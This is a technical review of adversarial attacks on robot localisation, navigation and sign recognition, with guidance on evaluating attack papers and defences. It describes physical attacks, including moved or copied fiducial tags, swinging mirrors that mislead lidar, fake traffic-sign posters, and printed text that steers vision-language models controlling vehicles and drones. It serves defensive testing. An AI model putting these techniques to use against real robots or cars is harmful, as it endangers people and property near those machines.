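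They also identify other moments when the program is vulnerable. It saves a new reference image only when the view has changed enough, and it uses these images to correct recent errors. A robot that waits for a minute at a lift gets few corrections, so an attacker has longer to build up an error. If an attacker covers distinctive objects so that too few points match, the program loses its position, and the robot slows down or turns around to look for familiar points. In a plain corridor, hanging a few sheets over the noticeboards might be enough, and a tester can try this without any software.

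Attackers with access to the images can do more. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025), tampering with depth images was especially damaging, but this attack alters the image data rather than the robot's surroundings.

### Recognising places from stored images

Visual place recognition estimates a robot's position by matching its current view to stored images. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the robot estimates that it is where the stored image with the closest list was taken. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025) tests how easily an attacker can corrupt this match.

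In their main experiments, they overwrote part of the list for the current view with a single repeated value, random values, values from an earlier view, or values from a randomly chosen stored image. They tested each kind in a scattered and a clustered form. A repeated value or random values did little harm, and values from an earlier view did little more. Values from stored images caused by far the largest errors, especially in an office, where many corridors already look alike. With a mixture of attacks, errors rose sharply once about half of the list was false.

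A separate test changed the images themselves, using a one-step version of the usual white-box attack. The researchers computed the changes on one network, MixVPR, and tried them on three others. The table shows how often the best match was within 3 m of the correct place on a city drive.

| Network | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| MixVPR (used to compute the attack) | 86.2% | 24.5% |
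| NetVLAD | 68.0% | 45.6% |
| SALAD | 84.8% | 67.9% |
| AP-GeM | 71.1% | 60.2% |

These results are upper estimates for this kind of attack, because the program knew the true position of every image when it computed the changes. They are evidence that resemblance to another real place does more damage than noise, which fits the loop-closure attacks. But all the attacks changed the images digitally, not the scene itself, so the results don't show how often a physical attack, such as putting up a poster, would succeed.

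*Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (Li and Shang, 2026) describes an attack on systems that compress each list into a short code to save memory. The share of correct matches fell from 85.2% to 47.1% with one network and 32-bit codes. The paper's text gives the second figure as 36.9%, but its results table lists that number for 16-bit codes. The attack needs the network's weights, and in the robot tests it ran on the robot's own computer.

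### How good an attack detector has to be

Malone and colleagues also asked whether a robot could limit the damage if it had a detector that flags attacked images. They simulated the detector instead of building one. It raises an alert with one fixed probability when an image is attacked and another when it isn't.

The simulated robot can drive fast or slowly. Its route is divided into zones, and in each zone one speed is safer, with a 10% chance of attack on each image instead of 70%. The robot doesn't know where the zones begin or which speed is safer. After 10 alerts it takes 10 images at each speed, counts the alerts, and continues at the speed with fewer. Speed represents anything a robot could change, such as its route or the sensor it uses.

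If the detector catches a share $t$ of attacks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of normal images, the expected share of images with an alert is

$$\text{safe speed: } 0.1\,t + 0.9\,f \qquad\quad \text{other speed: } 0.7\,t + 0.3\,f$$

The difference is $0.6\,(t - f)$, so the detector helps only if it flags attacked images more often than normal ones. The table shows the expected number of alerts in 10 images, calculated with this formula, and the average position error the researchers measured for NetVLAD in the office.

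| Detector: attacks caught / false alarms | Alerts at the safe speed | Alerts at the other speed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.35 m |
| 50% / 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.40 m |
| 60% / 40% | 4.2 | 5.4 | 1.02 m |
| 75% / 25% | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.69 m |
| 85% / 15% | 2.2 | 6.4 | 0.57 m |
| 95% / 5% | 1.4 | 6.8 | 0.49 m |

A detector with a true alert rate of 75% and a false alert rate of 25% gives the safe speed fewer alerts in about 88% of comparisons, and it roughly halved the average error for most of the networks and places tested. With rates of 60% and 40%, the safe speed gets fewer alerts in only about 62% of comparisons. Further improvements to the detector brought smaller and smaller gains.

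The largest error hardly changed. It was 35.5 m both with the 75% detector and with no detector, and a single error of that size can send a robot to the wrong end of a building. The simulation also made the detector look better than it should by treating its mistakes as independent from image to image. A real detector that misses a pattern once will probably miss it again in the next image, and an attacker can look for patterns that it misses. The halving therefore depends on assumptions that need checking with a real detector.

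### Moved, copied and covered markers

Many warehouses make localisation easier with fiducial markers, printed black-and-white tags that each carry a number. The robot measures its distance and angle to a tag, looks up the tag's position on its map, and calculates its own position.

If someone moves a tag 2 m along the wall, the robot's estimate is wrong by 2 m in the opposite direction. If a tag on a stand turns by 5 degrees, a robot 4 m away gets its position wrong by about 35 cm and its heading wrong by 5 degrees. The heading error adds another 87 cm over the next 10 m unless the robot sees a correct tag. A copy of a tag in another aisle can make the robot's estimate jump to the original tag's position. If a tag is covered, the robot has to rely on odometry until it sees the next one.

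In *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks*, Li (2025) considers fake copies of AprilTags, a common type of marker, unlikely to be a problem in closed places such as warehouses, where the operator controls all the tags. That seems too optimistic for a warehouse with temporary staff and visiting drivers, since anyone with a phone and a printer can copy a tag. Li proposes electronic tags that change their pattern at agreed times, so that a copy soon goes out of date, but reports no experiments.

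*Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* (2021) proposes markers with a microscopic structure that nobody can copy. A robot would have to inspect them up close at regular intervals, because a good fake could still pass from a distance. Neither proposal does much against someone moving or covering a genuine tag.

### Mirrors that mislead laser mapping

Glass and mirrors cause errors in laser mapping even without an attacker. According to *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization* (2024), a laser pulse that hits a window may return the distance to the glass, a reflected object or something behind the glass. Software can find some of these reflections from their brightness and angle.

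*MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on robots that estimate their movement by matching each laser scan to the previous ones. The attacker, who knows the robot's route but not its software, places a mirror beside the route. The scanner records phantom points behind the mirror. Swinging the mirror from side to side moves these points between scans, and the matching software counts part of that movement as the robot's own.

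The swing must not be too fast, because the software ignores points that have moved too far. If the mirror turns by $\Delta\theta$ between two scans, a phantom point at distance $r$ moves by

$$2r \sin\Delta\theta$$

If the mirror turns at 7 degrees per second and the robot scans ten times per second, a phantom 20 m away moves about 49 cm between scans. The program searches for the mirror position and angle that keep phantoms a large share of the scan for as long as possible, because later scans usually correct a brief disturbance. The table gives the position error in metres for three mapping programs.

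| Program | Simulation, no mirror | Simulation, mirror in a random place | Simulation, mirror in the computed place | Outdoor test with a wheelchair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 0.06 | 0.43 | 3.31 | 6.03 |
| FAST-LIO2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 2.29 | 3.46 |
| GLIM | 0.21 | 0.55 | 2.90 | 4.77 |

In the outdoor test, someone swung an ordinary full-length mirror (1.6 by 0.8 m) by hand as an electric wheelchair with a modern lidar passed. The lidar can distinguish its own pulses from others, which protects it against lasers aimed at the sensor but not against a mirror, because the mirror reflects the lidar's own pulses back.

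The simulated mirror stood 1.5 m from the route, and beyond 3 m the computed mirror position lost most of its advantage over a random one. The wheelchair didn't steer by the false estimate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the error would make it turn the wrong way. The programs build their map as they go. A robot that compares scans with a finished map may be harder to mislead, because phantoms behind a wall don't fit that map, but Nagata and colleagues didn't test this.

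Bouferroum and colleagues designed their filter, which removes phantom obstacles, only for flat, stationary mirrors, and they didn't measure its effect on position estimates. An operator therefore can't count on it to protect those estimates.

### Tests with tape, tags and a mirror

A tester needs the robot's true position to compare with its estimate. The simplest way to find it is to mark ten crosses on the floor with tape, measure where they are on the map, and send the robot to each one. The error is the distance between the cross and the robot's centre. Five rounds without interference show the normal drift, and at least one round should include the plainest corridor.

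The tester then moves one tag by 1 m, covers another, and puts a copy of a third in a different aisle, running a full set of trips after each change. If the robot uses laser mapping, a colleague stands 1.5 m from the route with a full-length mirror, first holding it still and then swinging it slowly. If the robot uses cameras, it waits for a minute in front of a large screen showing a moving pattern.

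For every change, the log should record the largest position error, whether the robot noticed the conflict and stopped, and how far it drove before the estimate was correct again. The robot should drive slowly during these tests, with someone at the emergency stop. The operator should save a copy of the map before the first test and restore it afterwards, because a false loop closure may stay in the map after the objects that caused it are gone.

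## Reading the reported success rates

The logs from these tests record where a robot went, how long it took and what went wrong. Research papers usually reduce such logs to an attack success rate (ASR), but the same rate can describe very different results. Burbano and colleagues report 92% for their sign on the debris-covered roof, meaning that the sign diverted 92% of simulated flights to the wrong place. Ling and colleagues also report 92%, for GPT-4 Turbo on their ground vehicle, but their figure is the share of answers that contained a word the attacker wanted, which doesn't show where the vehicle ended up.

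### What the papers count

The table lists the event that each paper counts. The failure rates for whole trips are 100% minus the published success rates.

| Paper | Event counted | With the attack | Without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, single views | The network misses the object in one image | 98.35% | 19.01% |
| Chen and colleagues, whole trips | The robot doesn't find the object | 27.54% | 5.15% |
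| Ling and colleagues, vehicle | The answer contains the target word | 80 to 98% | Not given |
| Burbano and colleagues, photographs | GPT-4o outputs the attacker's command | 88% | 4% |
| Burbano and colleagues, drone simulation | The drone goes to the dangerous roof | 92% | 0% |
| Yang and colleagues, R2R | The robot stops at the object | 75.98% | 0.98% |
| Yang and colleagues, R2R | The robot ends where the attacker wanted | 21.61% | 3.66% |
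| Yang and colleagues, R2R | The robot misses its own goal | 46.15% | 17.58% |
| *AdvNav* | A trip that succeeds without the noise fails with it | 49.70 to 87.30% | 0% by definition |
| Szvoren and colleagues, simulation | The program places the obstacle in time | 91.3% | Does not apply |
| Szvoren and colleagues, simulation | Extra travel time | 17.8 s (36%) | Does not apply |

Restyled furniture "works" in 76%, 46% or 22% of cases, depending on which row of the table a reader quotes.

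Ling and colleagues' rule is the most lenient, because an answer such as "the bag tells me to stop, but I will go on" would also count as a successful attack. Such answers were unlikely on the vehicle, where the model chose from a short list of commands. But a vehicle sometimes has to stop or turn anyway, and the published tables don't include trials without the text, so a reader can't subtract those cases.

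Reported drops in success rate can also mislead, because some are in percentage points and others are relative to the original rate. In Yang and colleagues' R2R tests, the robot's success at its own goal fell from 82.42% to 53.85%. That is a fall of 29 percentage points, but the paper's text describes it as a cut of nearly 35%, because 29 is about 35% of 82. On RxR, it describes a fall of 33 points as a cut of 57%. Chen and colleagues' headline figure of 22.39% is a difference in points, so the comparable figure from Yang and colleagues' RxR tests is 33, not 57.

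### Failures that would have happened anyway

*EnvTrap* (2026), which studies objects rearranged around a robot to cause accidents, has a stricter rule. Let $h$ be 1 if a run ends in a hazard and 0 if it doesn't. The attack succeeds only if

$$h(\text{safe layout}) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad h(\text{altered layout}) = 1$$

If the robot also causes the hazard in the ordinary layout, that adds nothing to the attack's score. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) uses a similar filter for stickers with misleading words in a simulated household. It scores only the tasks that, without the stickers, the robot either completes or fails only at the last step, when it puts the object down.

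Neither rule is enough if the robot behaves differently on identical trips, as SPOC seemed to in the tests with room lights. If a robot fails at random on 20% of its trips, about 20% of the trips that succeeded once will fail on a second run, so a blank sheet of paper used as the attack would have an ASR of about 20%. Papers should therefore report the ASR together with the failure rate when the same trips are repeated without the attack.

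A report should give the task failure rate on the same trips with nothing added, with a harmless object of the same size in the same place, and with the attack. Suppose a warehouse cart fails on 4 of 50 trips past a bare wall, 7 of 50 past a sheet of random colours and 19 of 50 past the computed poster. The computed pattern then accounts for 12 failures in 50, or 24 percentage points. A comparison with the bare wall would give 30 points, which wrongly includes the effect of hanging up any large sheet.

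Chen and colleagues tested harmless patches of random colours on single views, at four levels of opacity. The network missed the monitor in 15.70 to 29.75% of views with these patches, compared with 19.01% without a patch. At one of the four levels, the network missed slightly less often with the random patch than without it, so differences of a few points are probably noise. They did not test random patches on whole trips, so the 22-point drop in navigation success may be partly due to the patch covering part of the object, regardless of its pattern.

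### From one view to a whole trip

The earlier estimate for 20 views of the monitor can be extended to longer trips. If the network misses each of $n$ views independently with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{at least one detection}) = 1 - p^{\,n}$$

With $p = 0.9835$ and $n = 100$, the robot would detect the monitor at least once on about 81% of trips, even though the attack has a 98% success rate. In the experiment, the robot found the monitor on 60% of trips.

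Neighbouring views resemble each other, so the true rate should be lower than 81%. If all the views on a trip succeeded or failed together, the robot would find the monitor on fewer than 2% of trips. The observed rate was 60%, which is what the formula gives for about 55 independent views. Correlation between views may not fully explain the lower rate, since the trips also used a different renderer and the robot didn't circle the monitor at fixed distances as the test cameras did.

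The formula is also very sensitive to $p$ when $p$ is close to 1. The 98.35% corresponds to 119 missed views out of 121. With one more miss, the predicted success over 100 views would fall from 81% to 56%, and with one fewer it would rise to 92%. A test on a hundred or so images therefore can't precisely predict the result of a trip. Testers should count the trips on which the robot never detects the object, and measure the single-view rate only to help explain those failures.

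### How many runs stand behind a percentage

Chen and colleagues report 100 test trips for each kind of object, but 100 trips can produce only whole percentages, and their results include 93.75%, 56.25% and 78.57%. The counts below are inferred from the printed percentages and do not appear in the paper.

| Printed success rate | Object and condition | Smallest count that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 93.75% | Plant, no patch | 15 of 16 |
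| 62.50% | Plant, patch | 10 of 16 |
| 94.11% | Bed, both | 16 of 17 |
| 78.57% | Sofa, patch | 11 of 14 |
| 81.25% | Toilet, no patch | 13 of 16 |
| 56.25% | Toilet, patch | 9 of 16 |

The plant's 62.50% could be 5 of 8 trips, but its 93.75% needs at least 16. Multiples of these counts, such as 32 or 48 for the plant, also fit, but 100 trips per object doesn't. Perhaps 100 was the total for all six objects. The plant, bed, sofa and toilet would then account for 63 trips, and the only split of the other 37 that fits the reported rates is 25 for the monitor and 12 for the chair.

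The counts matter because small samples produce large differences by chance. If the toilet results are 13 of 16 and 9 of 16, there were 10 failures in 32 trips, 3 of them without the patch. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would divide the failures so unevenly. If the patch had no effect, the probability that exactly $k$ of the 10 failures fall among the 16 trips without it is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{16}{k}\binom{16}{10-k}}{\binom{32}{10}}$$

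$P(0)$ to $P(3)$ add up to 12.6%, and doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives $p \approx 0.25$. A useless patch would therefore produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. A tester would need roughly 50 trips under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 81% to 56%.

The evidence for an overall effect is much stronger. The smallest counts that fit the published rates for all six objects give 74 trips under each condition, with failures rising from 5 to 20, and the same test then gives $p \approx 0.002$. The patch very probably reduces success, but the published numbers are too weak to rank the objects by how well it works on each.

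The single-view figures have a similar problem. The paper describes 120 viewpoints, 20 for computing the patch and 100 for testing it. But all 13 different miss rates in its tables match a whole number of views out of 121, and most don't match a whole number out of 100. Since 121 is close to the total of 120, the test may have included the viewpoints used to compute the patch, which would make the attack look more effective. This is also only an inference.

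Sometimes the check confirms a reported figure. Szvoren and colleagues' 91.3% matches 63 of their 69 simulated runs with the attack. The check can also give a minimum number of trials when a paper leaves the number out. Ling and colleagues don't say how many physical trials they ran, but several of their rates round to 99%, which requires at least 67 trials for each rate.

A large sample is less useful if the attack is tested on the same cases used to compute it. Burbano and colleagues' single sign for the landing task did almost as well on new images as on those used to compute it. When they computed a separate sign for each image, the signs worked on 84% of those images but only 48% of new ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the restyled object stopped the robot in 98% of the runs used to compute it and 76% of new runs. The figure for new cases is the one to quote, unless the attacker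 can know in advance exactly what the robot's camera will see.

### Which attacks reached a real machine

Many of these attacks exist only in simulation, partly because physical tests are expensive. According to *Not What You Asked For*, most university groups cannot afford to buy a robot arm platform and furnish several test rooms. The patch by Chen and colleagues, the restyled furniture by Yang and colleagues and the noise in *AdvNav* have not been tested physically. The table shows what others did with real machines.

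| Paper | Machine | Runs | Light | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szvoren and colleagues | Four-legged robot | 3 with and 3 without the attack in each of 3 layouts | Makes no difference | The robot's cost map |
| Li and Shang | Wheeled robot and drone | 6 routes | Outdoors | Data in the localisation software |
| Burbano and colleagues | Small robotic vehicle | Photographs from its camera | Good and poor | Printed signs in the scene |
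| Ling and colleagues | Ground vehicle | Number not given | 11:00, 18:00 and 21:00 | Text on a bag, a book, a screen and a wall |
| *Beyond the Patch* | Robot arm | 30 for each of 2 objects | Several conditions | The surfaces of a cube and a cylinder |

All five rows are "real-world tests", but in the top two the researchers did not change the surroundings. Li and Shang's robots drove outdoors and compared ten camera images a second with 500 stored ones. The researchers computed the attack beforehand on a separate computer, and a program inserted it into the localisation software once a second. The robots' position errors were real, but a visitor without access to the software could not have caused them.

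The arm tests are the most systematic, with 30 trials for each object that combined five starting positions of the hand with six poses of the object. The attack was only slightly less effective in reality than in simulation. But an arm views objects from close by, while a navigating robot sees them from several metres away for most of its approach. The best evidence for machines that move through a space is still the umbrella test, with ten flights for each of three commercial drones, and the test in which a hand-swung mirror shifted a wheelchair's position estimate by several metres.

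### What happened when researchers tried commercial cars

Research on traffic signs is several years ahead of research on robot navigation because cars that read signs are widely sold. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The attack altered signs in ways a driver would hardly notice, and the changes were computed without access to the car's software. Other researchers attacked lane-marking detection.

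Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how far the sign attacks carry over to ordinary cars. Their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, lists six earlier projects that hid or faked signs with stickers or posters. Only two of the six had tested a commercial car, each using one car model and one attempt per test. For their own experiment, they borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands. They rebuilt three published hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop the software from detecting a sign, and computed each on two openly available models. With the signs that each car can read, this made 30 combinations.

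The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons with 25,000 to 30,000 lux of light. An attack counted as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, both with a stop sign and the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks tried on models other than those used to compute them.

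Poor copies of the attacks are an unlikely explanation, because the rebuilt versions did about as well as the published ones or better on the original models. But each combination was run only three times. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one of eight cases, so some of the 28 may work occasionally. An exact binomial interval can be computed even when all three results are the same, although Wang and colleagues write that they can't compute statistical significance in that case. The 95% interval for the true success rate is 0 to 71% after three failures and 29 to 100% after three successes.

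Wang and colleagues found a likely cause in the cars' memory. In a separate test they showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove on. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment while the car approaches, whereas an appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, has to work only once. If the approach has $m$ moments that are long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds at moment $j$ with probability $f_j$, then

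$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad \text{appearing} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j), \qquad m = \frac{d}{v\,t}$$

Here $d$ is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time it needs to memorise a sign. Suppose a hiding attack and an appearing attack each fool the camera network in 50% of images, and $m = 5$. The hiding attack then succeeds on 3% of approaches and the appearing attack on 97%.

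The researchers then recalculated older results this way. RP2, a hiding attack, had fooled its own model in 57% of images but succeeded in 6.6% of whole approaches. Another method, SIB, has a hiding version and an appearing version. The hiding version looked about three times as effective on single images, but over whole approaches it succeeded 45% of the time and the appearing version 88%. A refinement to an appearing attack had raised its success on single images by 22 percentage points, but raised its success over whole approaches by about two, from 98.2% to 100%.

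Driving slowly was the safe choice for a test on a car park roof, but the formula also suggests that the resulting 6.67% may underestimate how well hiding attacks work at road speed. A car that first detects a sign at 50 m has about 22 seconds to read it at 5 mph, and about 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a hiding attack has an independent 90% chance of working in each second, it hides the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 66% of the time at 30 mph.

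Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the appearing kind of attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make 60 cm posters that look like graffiti or a logo but that the software reads as a traffic sign. They drove two commercial cars past the posters ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, moving each car away between runs to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. The cars, signs and methods differ from those in the hiding tests, so 97% and 6.67% aren't directly comparable, but the difference is in the direction the formula predicts.

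In the image-level tests, the false stop sign fooled the network in 85% of video frames in sunshine (about 18,000 lux), 75% under cloud (7,000 lux) and 48% at night (80 lux). The false speed limit sign fooled it in more than 96% of frames in all three conditions. Offices are usually lit at a few hundred lux and corridors often at about 100, so for most indoor robots the night figures are more realistic than the sunny ones.

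Ma and colleagues also checked whether a simulated car would brake. It stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs but never for the SIB version, although that version had fooled its own model in 98.6% of digital test images. They attribute this to the car detecting the SIB sign at too short a range to react in time.

For a slow indoor robot that remembers what it has seen, the formula favours the attacker who adds something. A cart approaching at 1 m/s from 10 m away has ten seconds in which it could recognise a pallet or be fooled once by a false closure sign. If a robot acts only on its latest image, the attack has to work at the moment of decision.

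### A checklist for reading an attack paper

1. Write down the exact event that counts as a success. If it is a model's output, look for a separate figure for what the robot did.
2. Find the rate of the same event without the attack, and with a harmless object in the same place. If the paper gives only the first, the pattern itself may deserve less credit than it gets.
3. Check whether the paper left out trips that failed without the attack. If so, look for a repeat of the unattacked trips.
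4. Convert every "reduction" into percentage points.
5. Multiply each percentage by the stated number of runs. If the result is not close to a whole number, look for a count that fits.
6. Put small counts into a Fisher's exact test calculator before believing a difference between two conditions.
7. Find out whether the images, instructions, buildings and models in the test were new to the attack.
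8. Establish whether the researchers altered the surroundings or only the robot's data.
9. Compare the distance, speed, light and camera with those in your own building. Pay particular attention to how long the robot has the object in view.
10. Ask the manufacturer whether the robot remembers detections. If it does, test false signs and false objects before hidden ones.
11. Look up the version of the robot's software or model, and repeat the test if yours is newer.

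## Defending what the robot sees

Papers about defences usually report how far the attack success rate fell, so the checklist for attack papers applies to them too. The reader should also check whether the attacker in the test knew about the defence.

Wang and colleagues write in their survey that research on patch defences for navigating robots is limited and that most existing defences were designed for other tasks. Little seems to have changed since 2025. As of November 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which a navigating robot using one of the defences below made complete trips past a printed patch designed by someone who knew the defence. The evidence for these defences comes from tests on photographs, simulated faces and cars, and robot arms.

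### Attacks that take the defence into account

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in use and includes it in the computation. If $g$ is a defence that cleans each image before the network $f$ receives it, the attacker looks for the patch $P$ that gives:

$$\max_P \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[ L\big(f(g(A(x, P; t))),\, y\big) \big]$$

Here $A(x, P; t)$ is the image of scene $x$ with the patch in view under viewing condition $t$, and $L$ and $y$ are the loss and the correct answer, as before. An ordinary attack leaves out $g$.

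Defences tested only against ordinary attacks have often failed later, for two main reasons. Some recognise patches by features that older patches happened to share, and an attacker can compute a patch without those features. Others contain a step, such as blanking out pixels, that leaves the attack program with no useful direction in which to change the patch. The program gets stuck, so the defence appears to work even though a successful patch may exist. An attacker can get around this with a technique called BPDA, which runs the real defence on each image and uses a smooth approximation of it only to compute the direction.

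In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested existing defences that clean the image first and found that simple white-box attacks easily broke most of them.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training shows the network attacked images during training, together with the correct answers:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\mu\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \mu),\, y_i\big)$$

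For each training image $x_i$, the inner maximisation searches for the change $\mu$ that most increases the network's error, with no pixel changing by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer minimisation then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the changed images. This makes the network more resistant to such changes but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, measured this drawback on a four-wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about 1 m. Its network uses laser readings to choose one of seven movements. The researchers replaced the small changes $\mu$ with sets of dangerous readings, such as all those in which an obstacle is less than 20 cm ahead, and trained the network never to choose a forward movement in response. Their method computes an upper bound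 on the error over the whole set, so the result is proven for every reading in the set. They then drove the robot through seven scenarios.

| Training | The network never drives forward if | Accuracy on ordinary readings | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (no guarantee) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | three neighbouring laser beams measure under 20 cm and the rest up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
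| Level 2 | one beam measures under 20 cm and the rest up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | one beam measures under 20 cm and the rest up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Some readings made the standard network drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. But the level 1 network could not get around boxes or through a narrow hallway, which a delivery robot has to do every day. A fixed rule that blocks forward movement whenever a beam measures under 20 cm would give a similar guarantee without retraining the network.

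The robot's second network recognised hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. With standard training, it misread 2 gestures across the seven scenarios. Adversarial training with changes too small for people to see ($\varepsilon = 2$ of 255 brightness levels) raised the number of misread gestures to 18.

The following year, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, used 456 models to test five newer ways of reducing the accuracy lost through adversarial training. In simulated driving, most of the normally trained networks completed all 200 runs in the seasons they had trained on. No network drove safely after strong adversarial training, and even those given a weaker form did worse than the normally trained ones in autumn scenes, which were new to all the networks. The researchers conclude that the loss of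 ordinary accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

One of its own results is more encouraging. On new gesture images, the best normally trained network was right 94.1% of the time but withstood the test attack on only 0.8% of images. A much larger network, trained with strong attacks and a technique that also disturbs its weights, was right 88.9% of the time and withstood the attack on 89.7% of images. An operator might accept the 5.2-point loss in accuracy. However, the researchers measured robustness with a single fast attack method, and a stronger attack would probably lower the 89.7% figure.

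Both papers used small changes to every pixel, whereas a poster changes a few pixels by any amount, so resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to the other. Some methods therefore paste computed patches into the training images. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these methods, DOA, on simulated images of 3D objects. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A patch computed without regard to the defence succeeded in 6.5% of cases, but an adaptive patch succeeded in 59.8%. On faces, DOA lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.9% to 79.6% and still failed to stop most white-box attacks.

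*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defends models that control robots directly from images and instructions. It retrains only the image encoder, so that the encoder's output is nearly the same for an image with or without a patch. According to the paper, the pasted patches sometimes cover important objects, which could make the encoder worse.

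### Finding the patch and removing it

An operator can avoid retraining the robot's main network by putting a filter in front of it. PatchZero (2022) trains a second network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch, then replaces the marked pixels with the average colour. Segment and Complete also extends the marked area to a complete shape. PAD needs no examples of patches, because it looks for regions that differ from the rest of the image in content and in how they compress. DIFFender uses an image generator to find the patch and redraw what might be behind it.

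Yang and colleagues compared these filters on the simulated objects. The patch covered a fifth of the box around the object in the front view. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Filter | Patch computed without regard to the filter | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 100.0% |
| JPEG compression | 92.4% | 100.0% |
| PAD | 27.1% | 90.5% |
| PatchZero, trained on computed patches | 5.3% | 80.7% |
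| Segment and Complete, trained on computed patches | 9.5% | 57.0% |
| DIFFender | 54.7% | 45.1% |

Ordinary patches succeed least often against PatchZero, but adaptive patches, made by an attacker who knows about the defence, beat it in 80.7% of cases, more often than they beat Segment and Complete or DIFFender. Oddly, adaptive patches did worse than ordinary ones against DIFFender. An attacker who knows about the filter could still use the ordinary patch, so the adaptive attack was evidently not the strongest available, and the true success rate against DIFFender is at least 54.7%.

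Filters also have trouble with patches that blend into their surroundings. In a driving simulator, the same researchers covered a quarter of the visible side of a car with different patterns and measured how well a network still detected the car. They used average precision, a score that rises when the network finds more cars and outlines them more exactly. The score was about 81% without an attack. Three noisy-looking patterns lowered it to between 28% and 36%, and the PatchZero filter restored it to about 75%. A fourth pattern, a camouflage mosaic in colours taken from the surroundings, lowered it to 38.9%, and the filter raised it only to 40.5%.

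The filter had trained on random noise or computed patches, so it had learned to detect strong, disorderly colours, which the camouflage lacks. A filter that also removed inconspicuous patterns would probably remove many real posters and pallets, and a pallet blanked out by the filter is as bad for a robot as one hidden by an attacker.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested removal in complete task runs, although with simulated robot arms. Their filter uses the arm's own control model, which gives more weight to some parts of the image than to others. Patches attract much of this weight, but so do the gripper and the object it is about to grasp. The filter therefore works in steps:

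1. It finds regions that keep attracting weight over time, and discounts those where the arm itself should be.
2. It tries nine edits on each region, such as greying, blurring or filling it in from the edges.
3. It accepts an edit only if the region loses weight and a different kind of edit leaves the rest of the image with a similar distribution of weight.
4. It keeps the chosen edit for 20 steps, then compares it with new candidates.

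Without a patch or a filter, the arm completed 68.8% of runs. The main attack reduced this to 0%. RECLAIM raised it back to 52.9%, and a faster version of PAD to 40.8%. When the filter ran at every step without keeping earlier choices, only 4.2% of runs succeeded, so a filter that does well on single images may still fail over a whole task.

On the longest tasks, success fell from 50% to 30% with the RECLAIM filter when no patch was in view. Those figures are probably 10 of 20 runs and 6 of 20, so the drop could be chance. But with a harmless grey square in the image, the filter lowered success on these tasks from 53% to 28% over 60 runs each, and with a scrambled pattern from 43% to 18%, so it very probably does harm on these tasks.

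Zhu and colleagues report no adaptive attack, and their patch stayed at one position in the image throughout each run. As a robot drives down a corridor, a poster moves across the image and grows, which would make it harder to find a region that keeps attracting weight. Every twentieth step took 5.9 seconds on a powerful graphics card, during which a cart moving at 0.5 m/s covers almost 3 m.

### A proof for patches below a set size

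A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the output, whatever its colours and wherever it appears in the image. The proof also covers adaptive attackers who keep to that size. Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defence against patches, but training it took too much computation for anything except small networks and low-resolution images.

PatchGuard and several other early methods use networks in which each internal value depends on only a small area of the image. A small patch can then corrupt only a few of the values, and the software can limit their influence on the result. This restriction also makes the networks less accurate at recognising objects. Such defences reached about 55% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, when ordinary networks reached 80 to 90%.

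Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoid this by covering parts of the image and leaving the network as it is. Their method needs a set of square masks such that any allowed patch lies completely under at least one of them. If the image is $n$ pixels wide, the patch at most $p$ pixels wide, and there are $k$ mask positions in each direction, then the distance $s$ between positions and the width $m$ of a mask are:

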